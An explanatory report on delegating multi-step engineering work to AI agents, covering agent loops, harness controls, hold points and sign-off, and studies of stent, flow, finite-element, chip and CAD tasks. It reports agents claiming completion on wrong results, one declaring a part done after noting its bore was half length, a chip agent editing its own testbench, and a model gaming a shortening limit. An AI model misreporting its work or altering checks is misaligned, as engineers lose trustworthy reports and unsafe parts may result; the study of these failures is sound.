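# AI agents in multi-step engineering work: what can be delegated safely and where human checkpoints belong

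## What does an AI agent do in an engineering workflow, and what is a human checkpoint?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. In engineering, those tools may include a CAD program (software for modelling parts in 3D), a solver that computes stresses, a code editor, or the commands that change a running server. For example, an agent can open the model of a joint, change a bolt, rerun the stress analysis and save a new drawing, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to size the bolt.

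A human checkpoint is a planned point where work stops until a person decides whether and how it continues. Engineers used checkpoints long before language models existed. For example, a second engineer checks a calculation before anyone orders steel, and an inspector accepts a weld before the painter covers it.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the local environment, such as the working folder, into a text called the prompt. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is one action through software, such as running a solver or editing a file. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer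 prompt back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, and control goes back to the user.

That last message is often a completion claim, which is the agent's statement that the task is done and the requirements are met. It can also be a question to the user. In either case, the main product is usually the files the agent wrote or changed, so a person who reads only the message has not seen the work.

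Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models*, use the same loop for mechanical parts and write it as a formula. At step t the state sₜ holds the task and everything that has happened so far. The model writes a line of reasoning Tₜ and chooses an action aₜ, and the tool returns an observation oₜ. The next state is

sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, Tₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

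Each new state contains everything in the previous one. If the agent enters a material property early, every later choice is based partly on that value, whether or not it is correct.

For stress analysis, Guo and colleagues give the model functions to load the geometry, define the material, configure the mesh, apply loads and supports, run the solver and plot the results. The model can also call a function to get help from a person. This is not a checkpoint in the sense used here, because the model chooses when to call the function and nobody has planned where the stop will come.

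### The harness around the model

The harness is the ordinary program around the model that runs its tool calls, applies checks and controls when the agent stops or asks for human input. In the glossary for its coding agent, the AI company Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. An instruction in the prompt such as "ask before you delete anything" works only if the model follows it, but a rule in the harness can block the deletion whatever the model requests.

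*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews what harnesses usually contain. Limits on steps, time and cost keep a loop from running indefinitely. A sandbox, a closed-off working area, restricts the files and network addresses that an action can reach. Permission rules set which tools the agent may use and which commands need approval, and an organisation can set rules that a single project cannot override. The harness also logs each model response and tool call so someone can later trace how a result came about.

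Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. External tools that a user connects must enforce their own limits. An engineering firm that links an agent to its simulation cluster or parts database would have to build those limits itself.

The harness also manages the model's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills that window, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may be lost at this point, while those in the main project file survive because the harness rereads that file afterwards. A load limit is therefore more secure in that file than in a passing comment to the agent.

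The harness can also run deterministic checks, which are tests in fixed code that always give the same result for the same input. For example, a script can compare a part's mass with a limit.

### A lifting bracket in eight steps

Suppose a factory needs a steel bracket to carry a hoist. The bracket bolts to a column, and the hoist hangs from the bracket's arm, 150 mm from the column face. The hoist and its load have a combined mass of 500 kg. An engineer gives the job to an agent, which works through the steps below.

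| Step | What it produces | Who or what uses it next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | A file with the load, the available space, the bolt positions and the applicable standard | The agent in all later steps, and the person who checks the design |
| 2. Loads and material | Load cases, a steel grade and a stress limit | The agent, when it shapes the part and prepares the simulation |
| 3. Geometry | A CAD model | The meshing program, and later the drawing |
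| 4. Mesh and set-up | An input file for the solver | The solver |
| 5. Solving | A file of stresses and displacements, and a log with any warnings | The agent |
| 6. Reading the results | A decision to keep the shape or return to step 3, with a short report | The agent, and the person who checks the design |
| 7. Drawing | A drawing with dimensions, tolerances, material and welds | The checker, then the person who approves it |
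| 8. Release to manufacture | A decision that makes one revision of the drawing valid for production | The buyer and the workshop |

In step 2, the agent multiplies 500 kg by 9.81 m/s² to get a force of about 4.9 kN. It also has to decide how much to add for the jerk when the hoist starts, which this example leaves out. The agent picks a steel that begins to deform permanently at 355 MPa. With a design factor of three, chosen here for illustration, the stress must stay below about 118 MPa.

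In step 4 the agent divides the shape into a mesh of small elements so that the solver can compute how each one deforms. The set-up file defines what the simulation computes: loads, materials, mesh, solver settings and boundary conditions, which include where and how the part is held in place. Much of the engineering judgement goes into this file, but the solver doesn't check whether the values are right. It will compute stresses for a load of 4.9 kN or 490 N, whichever it is given. A slip of that kind can produce a silent failure, a wrong result that raises no error and goes on to the next user as finished.

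The steps also differ in reversibility, meaning how fully, quickly and cheaply people can undo them. Up to step 7 the agent has changed only files, and people can replace a bad version with an earlier one. After step 8 the workshop cuts steel, and the bracket later carries a load above people. Software work has a similar divide between editing a copy of the code and changing the server that customers are using.

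### How engineers already control the chain

When people do all eight steps, the work passes through several controls in turn. The designer first rechecks the units, inputs and results, and an independent check follows. *Design Control* (Lara, Tifft and colleagues), a guide for inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduces the federal rule for nuclear plants. For the independent check, the rule allows a design review, an alternate or simplified calculation, or a suitable test programme. The checker must be someone other than the original designer but may work for the same organisation. If a test replaces the other methods for a particular feature, it must be run on a prototype under the most adverse design conditions.

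The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) adds in its own procedure that the check covers technical adequacy, not just drafting. For the bracket, a second engineer could treat the arm as a simple beam. The bending moment at the column is 4.9 kN times 150 mm, or about 735 N·m. If the arm is a plate 15 mm thick and 100 mm deep, its section modulus is 15 × 100² / 6 = 25,000 mm³, and the bending stress is about 29 MPa. The solver should show higher stress around holes and corners, but a result of 3 MPa or 300 MPa along the plain edge of the arm near the column would mean that one of the two calculations needs explaining.

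A design review is broader. Lara and colleagues define it as independent verification that a plant's design includes the characteristics it needs to perform its safety functions. In many firms, people from several disciplines meet to carry it out. Someone from maintenance may point out that the bracket blocks an access hatch, which no stress calculation would reveal.

Release is the formal act that lets others use the document. A change after release goes back through controls in proportion to those on the original design. For example, under the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *MRTS50 Specific Quality System Requirements* (2022), a specification for road contracts, a registered professional engineer must certify a change that affects the engineering intent or the function of the work. A change that only corrects the location of a buried service on a drawing needs only verification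 by the responsible designer or drafter.

### Hold points and witness points

During manufacture and construction, an inspection and test plan lists each work process with its inspections, the people responsible, the methods and the acceptance criteria. It also marks two kinds of points at which an outside party can intervene.

At a hold point, work stops until someone approves. In Queensland's road contracts, the contractor cannot continue without written authorisation from the Administrator, who manages the contract for the client. The contractor first submits evidence that the work is complete and has undergone the required tests and inspections, then allows at least one working day for an answer. The NRC's *§ 72.160 Licensee inspection*, a US rule for the storage of spent nuclear fuel, likewise requires a designated representative's consent before work continues, and the organisation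 must indicate any such points in its documents.

At a witness point, someone may attend, but work goes on either way. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads asks the contractor for at least one working day's notice, after which the activity may proceed whether or not the Administrator comes. NATSPEC's *0161 Quality (Construction)* (2013), an Australian specification for building work, also describes attendance as optional. At a hold point, by contrast, the work waits if nobody answers.

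For the bracket, the weld inspection before painting would be a sensible hold point, since paint hides the weld. The client might accept a witness point for a routine dimensional check. An agent that posts "starting the solver run now" and carries on has created something like a witness point, which can be useful but is not a checkpoint.

A problem with the work can also create a hold point. In Queensland, a report that work fails to meet the contract does this, and the contractor must show how it has amended its quality system to prevent a repeat before it can continue. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar mechanism for agents, called an escalation trigger. The agent runs by itself until the harness detects a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, and then halts for human input.

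### Four forms of human checkpoint

An approval prompt is a checkpoint where the agent asks permission before making a single tool call. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of documentation for Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the bracket job, a prompt might show the command that starts the solver. The engineer can judge from the command alone whether it is safe to run on that computer, but not whether 4.9 kN is the right load.

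Plan approval comes earlier and covers more. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal. Edits are normally blocked until the user approves the proposal, except in sessions with permission checks switched off. The user can send the plan back, approve it and still review each edit, or approve it and let the agent proceed. A plan for the bracket would state the load, the steel and the assumed supports before any geometry exists, when the user can correct a mistake in one sentence. Approving the plan does not cover the results, which don't exist yet.

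A stage gate is a check between two stages of work, which the work passes only if it meets criteria that people set beforehand. Between steps 6 and 7, the gate might require a peak stress below 118 MPa, support forces that add up to the applied load, and a stress that changes by less than 5 percent when the agent halves the element size. Software can compute all of these, and a person then uses the figures to decide whether the work passes. Setting the limits in advance matters because someone who has already seen the result can always choose limits that it meets.

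In a sign-off, a named, qualified person accepts responsibility for a result before anyone uses it. Sign-off belongs at or just before step 8. Anyone at the keyboard can answer an approval prompt, but sign-off depends on who the person is and what they have examined. In the United States, licensing rules require engineers who seal documents to have responsible charge of the work, meaning direct control and personal supervision.

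Products do not always use "checkpoint" in this sense. In Anthropic's glossary, a "checkpoint" is a saved state that the user can restore, and it does not stop the agent. Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. This review is a control on the agent, but it is not a human checkpoint, because a human checkpoint requires a person to decide. According to Anthropic, recent versions start in auto mode by default when a person works with the agent in a terminal or in the VS Code editor.

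### Verification and validation

Someone deciding at a stage gate on a simulation must settle two separate questions. One is verification, which means checking whether the calculation is done correctly. Roy's *Verification* defines it as ensuring that numerical results are sufficiently close to the exact solution of a mathematical model. For the bracket, the agent can refine the mesh until the stress converges, or run the solver on a simple beam problem with a known answer.

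Validation means checking whether the calculation describes the real thing. NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) defines it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". The model has to be compared with what NASA calls a referent, which may be the real system, a similar one or a more detailed model. For the bracket, the workshop could load a prototype and measure the strain in the arm.

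A simulation can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the model fixes the whole back face of the bracket to the column, while the real bracket hangs on two bolts and can pull slightly away at the top. The solver may compute the fixed version almost exactly, but a finer mesh won't correct the mismatch with the real bracket. Validation also covers only a certain range of inputs. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the range over which a model's results compare well with what they are checked against. A test with a vertical load, for example, gives little support for the model's predictions when a hoist pulls sideways.

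"Verification" and "validation" also have other meanings in related work. Lara and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking that design documents carry over information correctly from their sources, and NATSPEC uses "validation" to mean objective evidence that requirements for a specific use have been fulfilled. In software work, an agent in a "verification loop" keeps working until a test it can run passes. An agent's report that it has "verified the bracket" could therefore mean that the mesh converged, that the drawing matches the CAD model, or that a script finished without errors, and none of these would show that the bracket can carry the hoist.

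## How much engineering work can agents now complete?

Agents can now finish long stretches of engineering work without help, such as redesigning a part across a dozen simulations or turning a 219-word specification into the layout of a processor. Published success rates range from 0 to 100 percent. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted as success and how much of the problem they defined before the agent started.

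### A stent redesigned within 15 simulations

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The stent has five rings of zigzag struts, and each ring has twelve bends, called crowns. When a balloon expands the stent, the struts bend at the crowns, and too much strain (deformation relative to size) can damage the metal there.

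The researchers scored each design by the 90th percentile of the strains in its 60 crowns. Six crowns exceed that value, so lowering the score means bringing the strain in the other 54 below the new level. The expanded stent also had to be as wide inside as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal, within small tolerances the researchers fixed in advance.

The agent does not operate the simulation software. The work runs in a loop:

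1. The agent writes a short text file that sets values in the CAD model. It can change about 1,650 values, from the strut width of the whole stent to small bumps on the edge of a single crown.
2. A free check applies the geometry rules, builds the part in CAD and reports measures such as the metal volume. The agent can use this check up to 60 times, and only designs that pass can go on to simulation.
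3. The agent submits one to three designs, each with its reasons and a prediction of the results.
4. Fixed code meshes each design, simulates the expansion for about two hours and computes the score.
5. The agent receives a table of strains for every crown. It can also analyse the full results with its own Python programs before the next round.

The simulations are slow because the problem is nonlinear: the metal deforms permanently, changes shape a great deal and presses against the balloon.

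The agent had 15 simulations, including the one for the original design. Its thirteenth design lowered the score from 0.1604 to 0.1085, a drop of 32 percent, and met every limit. The model calls cost $19.44, and the run took 35 hours. Three quarters of the gain came from the first round, in which the agent tried three different concepts. To measure the noise in the score, the researchers rebuilt four designs with almost identical dimensions and simulated them again. The scores moved by at most 0.003, far less than the gain of about 0.052.

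The figure of 1,650 values overstates how many separate choices the agent made. It changed 1,263 of them at least once, but mostly by giving a whole family of crowns the same shape, and most of its designs can be described with only 27 to 40 values. Finding such a grouping is still useful, because a person normally has to find one before a conventional optimiser can start.

For comparison, the researchers ran Tosca, an industrial program that improves a part by shifting the surface of its mesh in small steps. From the same start and with the same number of simulations, Tosca lowered the score by 10 percent at its third simulation and then stopped improving. The researchers used its standard settings, with peak stress as the target, and acknowledge that an expert might get better results with a different set-up. Tosca did better when it started from a design that GPT-6 Astra had already reworked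 in a single reply, reaching a score 20 percent below the original design's. The agent's best design has legs a fifth longer than the original's, a kind of change Tosca cannot make by shifting the surface.

The agent's lead was smaller on a simpler problem, a single crown with four adjustable values. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier trials to choose each new one, lowered the strain by 8.6 to 15.4 percent. Language models lowered it by 10.1 to 22.3 percent in the nine sessions where they used all their simulations.

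### Did the simulation results guide the design?

GPT-6 Astra might have improved the stent without learning much from the simulations. Its first idea came largely from prior knowledge. When the researchers withheld the results for individual crowns, the model still proposed the same kind of change, though only about half as large.

To test the later rounds, Starostina and colleagues replayed the run up to a chosen point, then continued it twice with the real results and twice with results shuffled between crowns of the same kind. After the first round, the agent made 18 predictions about which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. With real results, 12 of the 18 predictions named a crown from the real worst five. With shuffled results, only one did, while 14 named a crown that the false tables showed among the worst five.

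The researchers repeated the test from the point just before the best design. Both continuations with real results changed the crowns that were most strained in the simulation, and neither continuation with shuffled results did. Two continuations per version are too few for a statistical test, and the agent's main reinforcement did not follow the false data. Even so, the test suggests that an agent that learns from simulation results will also learn from wrong ones.

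The simplified simulation in the loop left out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto the balloon before expansion, and damage to the metal. The researchers used an independent model that includes both, and takes 17 to 39 hours per run, to check a design from earlier pilot sessions. That design scored 25 percent better than the original in the simplified simulation. In the fuller model, its 90th-percentile crown strain was 14 percent lower, and its most damaged spot had 63 percent less damage at full expansion.

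The fuller model also showed drawbacks. The share of metal porous enough for small voids to start joining rose from 7.0 to 8.6 percent. Crimping took about 16 percent more force, and facing crown tips touched when the stent was fully crimped. The check did not cover the later design with the 32 percent gain, and the study did not test a physical stent.

### What people kept for themselves

Before the agent started, people wrote the simulation set-up, the list of CAD values that the agent could change (the geometry parametrisation), the format of the results, and the objective with its limits. The parametrisation took the most work, and every new part needs its own. The agent helped by requesting changes that the parametrisation did not allow. During the pilot sessions, for example, it asked for crowns with non-circular inner edges, and the researchers added controls for the edges before the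 next session.

The limits also had to be defined carefully. In early trials, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reduced the stent's percentage shortening by making the stent longer, which had no real benefit. The researchers therefore set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

The researchers did not let the agent do the set-up because of a separate test with six models. They asked each model, in plain language, to shape a bar so that it strains as little as possible when pulled, without adding metal or reducing the pulling force. The model had to set the objective and limits itself, prepare the input file for the solver and write code to extract the results. The researchers already knew the best answer, a bar of uniform width.

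| Model | Sessions | Sessions with a set-up that measured the actual task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 9 | 1 |

Qwen 3.5 had improved the single crown when people supplied the set-up, but it wrote a correct set-up itself in only one of nine sessions. In five sessions it never got its first design to run, although three of those came before the researchers fixed a problem with how the solver's error messages reached the model. In the remaining three sessions, the simulation ran but measured the wrong thing. For example, one set-up used a material that could not deform permanently, and another produced a pulling force of zero. All three were silent failures, because the model reported success.

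The other five models mostly succeeded, but only on one simple bar, and two of them had only one session each. Skill at improving a design is therefore weak evidence that a model can define the simulation behind it.

The stent result comes from two runs by a single model, GPT-6 Astra, and one of those runs helped to develop the loop. The original stent was an openly published research design, so the study does not show whether an agent could improve a modern commercial one. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its closing summary that the simulations did not validate the stent for fracture, fatigue or clinical use.

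### Flow simulation: completed runs and acceptable results

In 2025, success rates for agents that simulate the flow of air and liquids already looked high. Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Foam-Agent 2.0*, reported a success rate of 88.2 percent on 110 tasks in OpenFOAM, an open-source flow simulation program, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt gave the physical situation, geometry, boundary conditions, solver requirements and simulation parameters. The agent wrote the input files, ran the case and used error messages to correct the files. Without this correction step, the success rate was about 50 percent.

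A task counted as a success if the simulation ran, so the 88.2 percent does not measure how often the computed flow was right. *Foam-Agent* (2025), a companion paper, reports the same figure as an "execution success rate".

In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) accepted a task only if the run completed, the calculation was numerically sound, and the requested quantities, such as a drag coefficient, met set criteria. They compared their agent, EasyFoam, with Foam-Agent, MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 and ChatCFD. All four used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

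| Agent | 126 standard tasks: completed | 126 standard tasks: accepted | 100 harder tasks: completed | 100 harder tasks: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 28.6% | 4.8% | 8% | 0% |
| Foam-Agent | 59.5% | 4.0% | 27% | 0% |
| ChatCFD | 34.9% | 16.7% | 13% | 0% |
| EasyFoam | 97.6% | 41.3% | 72% | 6% |

Foam-Agent's 59.5 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier 88.2 percent because the two tests used different language models. Within the table, ChatCFD completed fewer standard tasks than Foam-Agent but got more of them right, so a higher completion rate does not mean more correct results. When Yin and colleagues doubled the allowed errors, the three older agents still had no accepted results on the harder tasks, so strict tolerances do not explain the gap between completion and correctness.

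In one flow simulation, the solver stopped after 145 of the required 500 iterations without reporting an error, because the input files still contained a stopping rule from a tutorial. EasyFoam, an agent that follows human-written procedures for flow simulation, detected the conflict, removed the rule and reran the case. The new result passed every test. On a subset of 63 standard tasks, removing those procedures and the repair step cut the agent's acceptance rate from 55.6 to 36.5 percent.

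Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, found a similar gap in simulations of wind around buildings. For each task, people specified what could vary, what had to stay the same, the numerical thresholds and the files to deliver. Complete, traceable files could earn up to 60 of 100 points. The other 40 depended on the numerical results, which a separate program recomputed from the raw output and compared with reference values. An agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored at least 60 on 28 of 30 tasks, but earned any of the other 40 points on only six. That number rose to 17 when the researchers built checks of the files and raw data into the harness.

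Both of these 2026 studies used fast, low-cost models, so their figures may understate what the strongest models can do. The benchmark *EngiWorld* (2026) tests seven frontier models on 1,301 tasks in 26 professional engineering programs and scores the files they produce. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100. On tasks that required several programs, 3.6 percent of runs succeeded.

### Finite-element pipelines and reactor data

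Finite-element programs compute stresses on a mesh, as in the bracket example. Zhang, Lao and colleagues (2026) report in *VFEAgent* that an agent wrote and ran such analyses in the commercial program Abaqus with 100 percent success, meaning that every script completed its job and produced a readable results file. A person supplied a drawing and a text with details such as materials and load magnitudes.

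The researchers scored the reading of the drawing separately. The agent's overall reading score was 0.70 out of 1, but it scored only 0.60 for detecting boundary conditions such as supports. For the bracket, a script could run without error even though the agent had missed one of the two bolts. The benchmark has only 15 cases.

*Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) claims a 100 percent success rate across more than 400 configurations of a drone wing. A run counted as a success if the mesh was built, the solver converged and nobody had to step in. The paper concludes from this that the system is trustworthy, but the results support only the narrower conclusion that it can reliably run many variations of one problem.

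Measured data make it easier to judge whether an answer is right. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications*, Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025) had agents build models of critical heat flux, the level of heating at which cooling suddenly gets worse and a reactor's fuel rods can overheat. People supplied about 24,600 measurements and specified the type of model, a group of neural networks that also estimates its own uncertainty. The agents then wrote the code, trained the networks and corrected their own errors.

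Liu and colleagues ran two agent systems ten times each, one with a single agent and one with several specialised agents. All 20 runs finished. On measurements kept out of training, the best multi-agent run had a root-mean-square error of 230 kW/m² and the best single-agent run had 234, compared with 229 for a model that human experts had tuned. The average across runs was about 250 for both systems, and the worst run reached 302, so a firm that runs such an agent once should expect a somewhat less accurate model than the experts'.

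### Chip design

Chip designers already use software to check that a circuit behaves as specified and that its layout follows the manufacturing rules. An agent can run these checks repeatedly as it works. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a processor that an agent from their company, Verkor, built in 12 hours from a 219-word requirements document. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. The processor follows RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Verkor says the layout is ready for manufacture and that the processor runs at 1.48 GHz and performs roughly like an Intel Celeron from 2011.

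People supplied the requirements, and the agent could compare its design with Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator. In a follow-up report, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor acknowledges that the first version needed a very precise specification and had weaknesses in reasoning about architecture and timing. It also reports an objection from others in the industry that the models may have seen open RISC-V designs in training, which would have made the task easier.

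*ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that went from a written specification to the layout of a small RISC-V system with no human intervention after the start. The system has about 224,000 standard cells, the basic building blocks of a digital circuit. The layout passed "physical sign-off", which in chip design means a set of software checks, not approval by a qualified person. One check compares the layout with the circuit it is supposed to contain.

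While fixing faults, the ChipOmni agent changed both the processor and the testbench, the code that tests the circuit. That may have been the right repair, but anyone relying on a passed test needs to know that the agent edited the test. The ChipOmni and Verkor results both end with a layout file, before anyone has manufactured and measured a chip.

People stayed more involved in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026). A person set the goals for each stage, suggested directions, approved work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design and verification, and the team measured each processor's performance on a reprogrammable chip.

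### Which steps agents do well once the problem is fixed

Agents do best when people have set the goal and the agents can use software to check how close each attempt comes to it. The stent agent received a score and a strain map after every simulation, and the chip agents could run rule checks on their layouts. In the flow studies, the agents could see whether the solver had crashed but could not see the reference values before the final scoring, so they could repair a crash more easily than a wrong answer.

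In the bracket job, an engineer could set the load, the supports, the 118 MPa stress limit and which dimensions may change. The agent could then shape the arm, run the solver, read the stresses and try again, which covers steps 3, 5 and 6. In step 4, agents are good at turning a complete description into files that run, but less reliable at working out the supports from a drawing or deciding what the simulation should measure. The studies give little evidence on steps 1 and 2, because people usually supplied the requirements, loads and materials.

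The set-up test suggests that stronger models can take over more of step 4, at least for simple parts. A firm can test this on its own work by giving the agent a similar problem with a known answer, such as a plain beam under a single load, and checking both the set-up and the result.

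## Why can a finished result still be wrong?

Engineering software does not check whether its inputs, such as the load on a bracket, are the ones the engineer wanted. An agent can therefore run every step and produce every file the engineer expects, but solve a different problem from the one the engineer intended.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort agents' errors by the harm they do and how easily people notice them. Their system, Paimon, simulates how atoms move in a material. The simulation advances in tiny time steps, measured in femtoseconds (fs), or millionths of a billionth of a second. Suppose the user asks for steps of 2 fs and the agent sets a different value:

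| Time step | What happens | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | The run takes longer, but the results are valid | Benign |
| 3 fs | The run finishes, but the computed thermodynamics are wrong | Silent |
| 10 fs | The simulation crashes | Loud |

A 3 fs step is closer to the right value than a 10 fs step, but it does more harm because nothing alerts the user. Park and colleagues note that people can catch such an error only by reading the simulation script.

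In one test, Paimon's script-writing agent, running on the small model GPT-5-mini, had to write scripts to measure how far lithium ions spread through a battery liquid. All 100 scripts passed the simulator's syntax check, but only one measured the right quantity. The agent had instructions to stop the whole system from drifting, but in the other 99 scripts it misused an option that subtracts the average motion of the lithium ions alone, which changes the measured distance. When a stronger model marked the relevant passages in the manual, the share of correct scripts rose to 66 percent.

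Park and colleagues also ran a full calculation of lithium diffusion 30 times with Paimon and 30 times with a single agent on GPT-5. Paimon completed 22 runs without errors, four with benign errors and four with silent ones. The single agent, which the researchers had not tuned for best performance, got 17 runs right, made silent errors in 12 and made a loud error in one. Across the 60 runs, 16 of the 17 serious errors came with no warning to the user.

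Whether an error counts as silent can depend on a one-sentence warning in the agent's report. In four of the Paimon runs, the data fell just short of a quality limit, but the agent reported the unconverged result when it should have extended the simulation. In three of these runs, it added that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer simulation, so Park and colleagues counted the error as benign. They counted the error in the fourth run as silent because the agent left out the warning.

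### Thirteen parts with exact measurements

To count silent failures, researchers need a reliable way to tell right results from wrong ones. In CAD, they can use the software's geometry engine, called the kernel, which can measure a solid exactly. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy (2026) used kernel measurements to test agents on 13 mechanical parts, including a washer, a stepped shaft, a plate with counterbored holes (holes with a wider recess for the bolt head) and an L-shaped bracket. In two of the tasks, the agent had to modify an existing part.

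The agent read a written specification and wrote Python code that built the part. The researchers had translated all the requirements into 122 checks on the solid, each with a published tolerance. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max) tried each of the 13 tasks three times under each condition, for a total of 156 attempts per condition.

An attempt counted as a silent failure only if three things were true at once:

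silent-failure rate = Pr(valid solid **and** agent reports "done" **and** at least one check fails).

This leaves out code that crashes, which the user would notice, and attempts where the agent never said it was done.

In the single-shot condition, the agent wrote the code once and never saw the resulting part. It reported completion in 153 of 156 attempts, or 98 percent. Of those 153 attempts, 98 produced a correct part, 33 produced no valid solid, and 22 were silent failures, in which the part was valid but wrong. Silent failures made up 14.1 percent of all attempts. A user who accepted every valid part reported as complete would have received a wrong one 18 percent of the time.

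The wrong parts were mostly far from the specification. Halving all the tolerances changed no verdicts, and quadrupling them let only seven of the 22 silent failures pass. Typical errors were a missing counterbore or bolt holes on a circle of the wrong diameter. In one case, Claude Haiku drilled holes 5 mm deep into a plate 8 mm thick, which from above looks the same as a plate with holes all the way through.

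### Measuring before claiming

In the tool-use condition, the harness ran the agent's code and returned the part's outer dimensions, volume and centre of mass, and the radius, position and length of each cylindrical feature. It did not return the target values or a pass/fail result, so the agent had to compare the measurements with the specification itself.

The harness also did not accept a claim of "done" sent in the same message as new code. The agent first had to receive measurements of the part that the code produced.

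Under this condition, silent failures fell to five of 156, or 3.2 percent, and the share of correct parts rose from 64.1 to 77.6 percent. The model processed about 13 times as much input text and produced twice as much output.

The improvement could have come from the measurements or from the rule. To separate their effects, Rodrigues and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. They gave the agents the same measurements but removed the rule, so the agents could claim completion in the same message as new, unmeasured code.

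| Condition | Correct parts | Completion claims that were right | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot, no measurements | 64.1% | 64.1% | 22 of 156 |
| Measurements, but no claim rule | 64.1% | 67.6% | 14 of 156 |
| Measurements and claim rule | 77.6% | 96.0% | 5 of 156 |
| Planner, coder and checker | 61.5% | 95.5% | 4 of 156 |

With the measurements but not the rule, the agents made no more correct parts than in the single-shot condition, and their claims were only slightly more reliable. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore credit the rule for most of the improvement.

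The evidence that the rule helps is strong for correct claims and weaker for silent failures. The rise in correct claims from 67.6 to 96.0 percent is far too large to be chance. The fall in silent failures from 14 to five is borderline significant (p = 0.056), and Qwen's silent failures rose from none without the rule to two with it. The researchers also ran the ablation for Sonnet and Qwen three months after the main tests, and used a different service to reach Sonnet, so the rule was not the only difference for those two models.

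The rule ensures that the agent receives the measurements, but it doesn't ensure that the agent acts on them. DeepSeek built a flanged bushing, a short sleeve with a collar, whose bore should have been 30 mm long but stopped at 15 mm. The harness returned that measurement. In its last message, the agent noted that the bore was half the required length and then declared the part done.

### Splitting the work between three roles

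In the last row of the table, one model played three roles. As planner it listed the steps, as coder it wrote the code, and as checker it compared the specification with the measurements. This arrangement produced the fewest silent failures, but it made fewer correct parts than a single agent with the claim rule. It also claimed completion in only 57 percent of attempts, compared with 81 percent for the single agent.

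Most of its 60 failures were easy to notice, because in 53 of them the coder never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the coder crashed more often because it received the checker's comments instead of the kernel's output. The checker held back three wrong parts, but also 11 correct ones.

The researchers also asked each role to list the part's dimensions and measured how much the lists disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement was 0.52 when the team failed to build anything. It averaged 0.107 when the team built a valid but wrong part, almost the same as the 0.105 for correct parts. Agreement between the roles therefore did not show whether a valid part was correct.

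### Can the agent's stated confidence help?

A user might hope to accept only the parts that the agent is sure about. This works if the agent's confidence is well calibrated, which means that of all the parts it gives a confidence of 0.9, about nine in ten are right. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. The researchers sort the attempts into groups by stated confidence and compute

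ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where nᵦ is the number of attempts in group b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

In the single-shot condition, the agents gave an average confidence of 0.97, but 64 percent of their parts were right. The calibration error was 0.32, and it fell to 0.09 with measurements and the claim rule.

AUROC, a separate measure, is the chance that a correct part gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. It rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Haiku and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek. For Qwen it fell to 0.50, because its confidence was 1.0 whether or not the part was right. Sonnet made no errors under the claim rule, so its AUROC could not be calculated. Across all conditions, silent failures had an average confidence of 0.93, so a firm that accepted everything above 0.9 would have accepted many of them.

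### A bracket with two correct readings

Thirteen of the 31 silent failures across the three main conditions came from the L-shaped bracket. Its specification gave a base of 60 × 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands inside the 40 mm, and 48 mm deep if it stands outside. The automatic checks required 40 mm, which matches the usual practice of giving the overall length of each leg.

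One of the study's co-authors, a practising mechanical engineer who had written neither the specifications nor the checks, graded 81 parts without seeing the automatic verdicts. The engineer interpreted the base the other way and passed nine of the 13 brackets that counted as silent failures. Ten of the 14 disagreements between the engineer and the checks came from this task.

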